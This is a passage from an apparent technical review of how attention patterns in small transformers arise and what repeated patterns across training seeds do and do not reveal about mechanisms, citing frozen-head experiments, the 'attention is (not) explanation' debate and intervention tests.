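The data largely determine how fast each of the competing solutions develops. Runs with different seeds but the same data statistics should therefore have the same delay, though runs stopped early could still differ in how far their attention had developed. Removing parts of a trained model confirmed that it uses the induction circuit, rather than memorised associations, for questions that require the list. The model answered 75 percent of these questions with only the circuit's three directions left, compared with 77 percent for the full model and 1 percent with only the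 memorised associations left.

### Training around frozen attention weights

To test how much a model's behaviour depends on training its attention weights, Zhong and Andreas froze the attention heads and perceptrons at their random starting values and trained only the token and position embeddings and the unembedding. With 1,024-dimensional embeddings, these two-layer models had a median accuracy of 100 percent over ten seeds on four tasks: modular addition, ten-digit addition, bracket balancing and the lookup task.

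In the lookup task, the model receives a list of markers, each followed by a value, and must output the value of a repeated marker. One of the models with frozen heads had the same kind of attention pattern as an induction circuit. Each value attended to its marker in the first layer, and the repeated marker attended to its value in the second.

Frozen heads can learn such patterns because the attention scores also depend on the embeddings, which are still trained. Training can find embeddings for which the frozen random matrices give high scores to the right tokens. When Zhong and Andreas froze the embeddings as well and trained only the unembedding, accuracy on the lookup task was 18 percent, about the same as with a plain sum in place of attention. Training only the embeddings restored it to 100 percent.

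Models with frozen heads need many dimensions to work well. At an embedding size of 16, they were right only 1.3 percent of the time on modular addition, while fully trained models of the same size reached 97.2 percent. Zhong and Andreas attribute the wide models' success to the fact that these tasks need only a few dimensions. Among 1,024 random dimensions, training can find a few in which the frozen layers already do something useful.

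The lookup result favours the view that the task determines the pattern, because a plain sum fails and a model whose attention weights can't change still reaches the familiar solution in a different way. The result is weaker evidence that fully trained models reach the solution in that same way, which Zhong and Andreas leave open.

Results with frozen heads don't show which algorithm modular addition favours. The frozen-head model scored 0.88 on both distance irrelevance and gradient symmetry, which Zhong and Andreas interpret as consistent with the clock algorithm. Its distance irrelevance is similar to that of Zhong and colleagues' clock example, but its gradient symmetry is much closer to that of their pizza example.

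Researchers could also directly test why seeds agree by giving each run of a one-head model a different random head, freezing it, and training only the embeddings and unembedding. They could then measure the distance between the resulting attention patterns. If the patterns were as close as those of fully trained runs, the agreement could not depend on how training changes W_Q and W_K. If the patterns were further apart but the runs were equally accurate, the task would allow more patterns than ordinary training usually finds. Zhong and Andreas report accuracy over ten seeds but show the lookup pattern for only one model, so they don't provide this comparison.

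## What a repeated pattern allows one to infer

If ten runs of a one-head model end with the same attention pattern, the pattern alone isn't enough to conclude that all ten work in the same way. Nor is it enough for the more ambitious conclusions that almost every other seed would lead to the same pattern, or that larger models contain a similar head. Each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

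### From pattern to mechanism

The pattern shows where a head attends, but not what the head passes on or whether the rest of the model uses it. Take a task in which the model reads four alternating letters, either A B A B or B A B A, and has to predict the fifth. At least three one-head models could solve it. The table gives each model's attention from the last position, with its predictions for one training input and for two inputs that break the alternation:

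| Model | Last row of the pattern | Source of the answer | A B A B | A A B B | A B B A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-letter copier | (0, 0, 1, 0) | Head copies the third letter | A | B | B |
| Letter switcher | (0, 0, 1, 0) | Direct path turns the last letter into the other one | A | A | B |
| First-letter copier | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Head copies the first letter | A | A | A |

The third-letter copier and the letter switcher have identical patterns, but the switcher's output-value matrix contains only zeros, so its head doesn't affect the output. The first-letter and third-letter copiers have completely different patterns, with a squared distance of 2, the maximum for one row. They still produce the same output on alternating letters, because the first and third letters are the same. All three models are equally accurate on the training inputs, and only unusual inputs can distinguish them.

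However, training is unlikely to produce the letter switcher. Training changes attention scores only when a shift of attention would change the output. If a head's output-value matrix is all zeros, no shift would, so its pattern would mostly reflect its starting weights, which differ between seeds. If ten runs agree on a pattern far from uniform, their heads probably affected the output at some point during training.

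Attention heads that matter early in training may not matter by the end. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied a small language model in which two heads in the same layer helped interpret ambiguous words. Disabling one did more damage early in training, while disabling the other did more damage later.

A single model can also produce different outputs with nearly identical attention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that told a language model not to use a certain word. In the group with the most failures, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1 percent of the attention when the model failed and 1.2 percent when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6 percent in both cases. These are averages over many heads, so attention in a few heads could still have differed.

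### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about this gap before most of them worked on transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied attention layers added to recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. Such a layer produces one row of weights over the words, and people often presented the highest-weighted words as the reason for a prediction.

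Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights can be read as explaining a prediction only if they agree with other measures of a word's importance, and if different weights would have led to a different prediction. Neither condition held reliably. In one example, a network rated a film review as almost certainly negative, with a score of 0.01, and attended strongly to the word "waste". They constructed weights that favoured different words, such as "was", and the score was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

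They also compared the ranking of words by attention with a ranking by gradient, which measures how much a small change to a word would change the output. On their correlation scale, 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Across seven classification datasets, the average correlations were between 0.07 and 0.49 for recurrent networks, and between 0.60 and 0.79 for networks that processed each word separately before the attention layer. A likely reason is that in a recurrent network the vector for "was" also contains information about nearby words, so attending to it instead of "waste" loses little information. A one-layer transformer resembles the networks that process words separately, because each value vector comes from a single token and its position.

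Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the learned weights aren't meaningless just because other weights would also work. A binary classifier's output depends on a single number, and the film reviews in one dataset average 179 tokens, so many sets of weights must give the same result. If a head averages n value vectors with d numbers each, keeping its output fixed imposes d conditions on the n weights, and the weights must also sum to 1. At least n − d − 1 independent changes to the weights then leave the output the same, as long as no weight becomes negative. With 179 tokens and one relevant number per token, there are at least 177 such changes.

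In one-head models with short inputs, attention can vary much less without changing the head's output. The head in Gross and colleagues' models takes a weighted average of four 32-dimensional value vectors. Unless those vectors are linearly dependent, any change to the attention weights changes the head's output. The change may still be too small to alter the model's answer, for example when weight moves between two copies of the same input number, whose value vectors differ only because of their positions.

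Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without finding a trained model that would produce them. They added that Jain and Wallace had not measured how much attention normally varies between training runs. To measure this, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different seeds. Attention was surprisingly similar across seeds on SST, a dataset of short film-review sentences. On hospital records labelled for diabetes, it varied so much for patients without the diagnosis that Jain and Wallace's altered weights looked less remarkable.

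In two further experiments, they forced the attention to be uniform, and they used fixed attention weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word separately. Some of these weights came from the ordinary model. Others came from an adversarial model, which they had trained to make similar predictions with different attention. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1:

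| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Simple network, learned weights | Simple network, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

On three of the four datasets, the learned weights were much more useful to the simple network than the adversarial ones. This suggests that the learned weights contain information about which words matter, not only about one model's internal arrangements. On the fourth dataset, Anemia, the adversarial weights worked just as well.

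The results also show that a researcher can't conclude that a model needs an attention pattern just because the pattern recurs across seeds. Learned attention made little difference to the score for SST, where the seeds agreed, and improved it most for diabetes, where they disagreed about one of the two classes. Text length may explain part of this contrast, since the hospital records average 1,858 tokens and the SST sentences only 19, and a longer text allows more ways to distribute the attention weights.

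### Whether an explanation can be unique

Even after intervening on the model as well as examining its attention, a researcher may find more than one explanation that works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list and test every candidate explanation. The networks had no attention heads and computed simple logical functions.

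One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Or it could check whether only the first is true, then whether only the second is, and return true if either check succeeds. These procedures always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

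To test a proposed procedure, Méloux and colleagues chose neurons to represent an intermediate step and replaced their activations with those from another input. If the proposal is right, the output should change as the procedure implies. Two different procedures passed this test perfectly in the same network, and each passed with more than one choice of neurons. The researchers also tried the opposite approach, first looking for parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves. They found many, each with several valid interpretations.

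Training models from more seeds doesn't establish which explanation is correct. If one explanation passes every test in ten runs, a rival explanation may also pass in all ten. Two researchers could also describe identical runs differently and report a disagreement that doesn't exist. Testing the same set of candidate explanations on every run at least prevents that mistake.

A one-head model without a perceptron allows fewer rival explanations, because a researcher has no hidden neurons to choose from and can write out the query-key and output-value matrices in full. Adding a perceptron brings back the kind of network that Méloux and colleagues studied. They suggest that predicting or controlling a model may not require a unique explanation. For researchers who want one, they discuss using stricter criteria and requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

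### Tests that connect a pattern to the output

Reading the output-value matrix is the test that takes the least work, and it immediately identifies the letter switcher, whose matrix is all zeros. Researchers comparing this matrix between runs should first subtract each row's average, because adding the same number to the score of every possible prediction has no effect. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a related correction for attention weights that accounts for the size of the transformed vectors, so that a large weight on a tiny value vector counts for little.

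Researchers can next replace the attention pattern and leave the rest of the model unchanged. With uniform attention, the third-letter copier gives A and B equal scores on A B A B, while the letter switcher is unaffected. Researchers can also move a pattern from one run to another. The third-letter copier still answers correctly on alternating letters when given the first-letter copier's pattern, so the distance between the two patterns doesn't affect performance on the task.

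Removing the whole head is a broader test, but the result can depend on what replaces its output. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) compared three replacements in a two-layer language model: zeros, the head's average output, and its output for a different text. The results were mostly similar, but for one head, only replacement with zeros showed a peak in importance during training. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every input, later parts of the model may rely on that constant. Setting it to zero then harms performance even though the head carries no information about the input.

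Another option is to delete tokens from the input. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith removed words and observed how soon the model's decision changed. Ranking the words by attention weight combined with its gradient predicted their importance better than ranking them by attention weight alone.

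These tests can show that a model uses a head without showing which rule the head follows. Rivière and Trott give an example from Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They used phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", in which the first word settles the meaning of the second. One head in layer 3 gave the first word 76 percent of its attention on average, so it seemed to resolve the ambiguity. But when they changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of", because it was following the simpler rule of attending to the previous token. Another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly".

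Disabling the heads would not have revealed the difference. Rivière and Trott set the query and key matrices of these two heads to zero, separately and together, and measured how well the model's representations still predicted human ratings of similarity in meaning. The share of the original score lost was about 21 percentage points larger than when they disabled other heads in the layer, so the previous-token head did help with ambiguous words in the original sentences. Only the changed sentences showed that it would stop helping when another word came in between.

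Predicting a model's errors is a better test of a proposed mechanism than predicting its correct answers, because it is harder. The models of Gross and colleagues are almost always right, so "the model outputs the largest number" already describes nearly everything they do. A good account of the mechanism should also predict which lists an average run gets wrong, roughly 13,000 out of 16.8 million.

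Researchers can also compare errors between seeds. If two runs each made 13,000 errors independently, they would have about ten in common. An overlap of thousands would need a common cause. The cause could be a shared mechanism, but some lists may be hard for any mechanism, such as those with several numbers just below the largest. The evidence for a shared mechanism is stronger if researchers can use the explanation from one run to predict which of these hard lists another run will get wrong.

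### From some seeds to all seeds of one recipe

Suppose that the tests confirm the same mechanism in every run. The lower bounds calculated earlier, such as 98 percent for 151 agreeing runs, then apply to new seeds of the same recipe. The recipe is everything except the seed: the architecture, the data, the distribution of starting weights, the optimiser and the length of training. The bound says nothing about a recipe that differs in any of these. Several changes have already made a difference in small models:

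| Change to the recipe | What it affected |
|---|---|
| Spread of the starting weights | Whether sorting models needed one head or two |
| Optimiser | Whether majority-vote models worked on longer strings |
| Gaps between numbers in the training lists | How two heads divided the sorting |
| Allowing repeated numbers | Whether a sorting head kept the next-larger pattern |
| Longer training | The output-value matrix of a one-head sorting model |

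Accuracy is a poor guide to which training changes affect agreement between attention heads across seeds. Bali and colleagues trained each of their language model architectures with Adam and again with AdamW, which adds weight decay. The two versions predicted text about equally well, but attention heads agreed more across seeds with AdamW. The gain was clear in the deeper models and in all the models without perceptrons, but small in two- and four-layer models with perceptrons.

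Bali and colleagues suspect that seeds diverge partly because weights grow too large. In 25 of 26 architectures, layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads. Eight of the 26 have only two layers, so their correlations could only be 1 or −1. In the other 18, the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.96, so the relationship is common but sometimes very weak. Layers also differ in many other ways. The AdamW comparison is better evidence because it changes the optimiser while keeping the architecture the same.

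Some changes need no test, such as writing the letters as X and Y instead of A and B, which makes no difference if the starting embeddings of all tokens come from the same distribution. Changes that could matter are practical to test in small models. If 59 seeds all agree, the lower bound on the share of seeds that learn the pattern reaches 95 percent. Running 59 seeds for a standard recipe and for each of five single changes to it would take 354 runs.

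Changing one thing at a time can miss how changes interact, though. In the majority task, wider embeddings helped models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent but made failures more common with AdamW. Testing every combination of five changes, with 59 seeds per combination, would take 1,888 runs.

### From one head to larger models

Whether a head in a small model has a counterpart in a large one depends on what counts as a counterpart. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which two heads can correspond: they can have the same function, be in the same place, develop at the same time, interact with similar parts of the model, or occupy a similar region of weight space. In one-head models, the head is always in the same place and has no other heads to interact with, so differences in place and interaction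 largely disappear.

Trott tested timing and place for previous-token heads, using nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For every head, he calculated the average attention from each token to the one before it:

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ A(i, i − 1), with i running from 2 to n

He followed the highest value in each model over 16 points in training. It rose sharply at around 1,000 steps, after about 2 billion tokens. The curves for two seeds of the same model size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for different sizes 0.95. The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, the heads appeared in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Rivière and Trott found the same split. The head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in about half of the nine seeds and layer 4 in the rest.

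The correlations are high partly because the curves have a simple shape, and any two curves that stay low and then rise once will be similar. If attention jumped at step 512 in one run and at the next measurement, step 1,000, in another, the two curves would still have a correlation of about 0.87. A correlation of 0.99 suggests closer agreement than that.

Larger models reached higher peaks, but they also have more heads (384 in the 410-million-parameter model, 24 in the smallest), and the highest of 384 values tends to exceed the highest of 24. Trott also notes that he measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions.

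Bali and colleagues studied head stability across more seeds, training 50 runs for each of 24 architectures with two, four or eight layers, and five runs for each of two 12-layer versions of GPT-2. The 24 smaller architectures had 8 or 16 heads per layer, and half of them had no perceptrons. The GPT-2 versions had 12 heads per layer. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was around the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers widened with depth.

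Heads in the middle layers were also the least like the other heads in their own layer. The stability scores come from best matches, and if all the heads in a layer have similar patterns, almost any of them will be a good match. The high stability of the early and late layers may therefore come partly from redundancy rather than from matching each head to its true counterpart.

When Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time, heads that were less stable across seeds tended to matter slightly more for prediction, especially in later layers. The correlations were small and noisy, but researchers still can't assume that the parts of a large model that vary between seeds are unimportant.

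Wang and colleagues trained a language model from four seeds. The model has two layers of eight heads each and about 3 million parameters. Every run developed a head that attends to the current token. Two of the runs had two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while the other two had one of each. With only four runs, the share of seeds that lead to two of each could be anywhere from 7 to 93 percent.

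The heads developed in similar ways despite the different numbers. Wang and colleagues tracked a version of the local learning coefficient for each head and grouped the heads by the shape of its curve. Groups based on the first run mostly identified the same types of head in the other three. A few heads ended up in the wrong group, such as a previous-token head grouped with the current-token heads.

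### Why more heads can differ in more ways

With more than one head, attention patterns can differ between runs without changing the layer's output. Suppose two heads have the same output-value matrix and attend to the same two positions. In one run, their weights are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). In another, both have (0.5, 0.5). A layer adds up its heads' outputs, and each position receives a total weight of 1 in both runs, so the output is the same. Yet each head's weights differ between the runs by a squared distance of 0.18. A single head with that output-value matrix could not change its weights in this way without changing its output, unless the two positions had the same value vector.

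Heads can also divide a function unequally. One previous-token head can have the same effect as two weaker ones, as may have happened in Wang and colleagues' runs. In models with several layers, the function can also move to a different depth, as it did in Pythia.

When heads share work, it is also harder to confirm a mechanism by intervention. In the 410-million-parameter model, Rivière and Trott disabled the six heads that attended most consistently to disambiguating words. Averaged over layers, this reduced performance by less than one percentage point more than disabling comparison heads did, and they found no difference in the best-performing layer. They suggest that other heads may do overlapping work. A one-head model has no other head to take over, so if its task requires attention, disabling the head should clearly reduce its accuracy.

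Because of this extra freedom, disagreement between the heads of large models is weak evidence that one-head models don't converge. Agreement between one-head models is also weak evidence that a large model will have a matching head in a particular layer. A head's function may carry over more reliably than the head itself, as with the direction for singular and plural verbs that Schiffman found in several language models.
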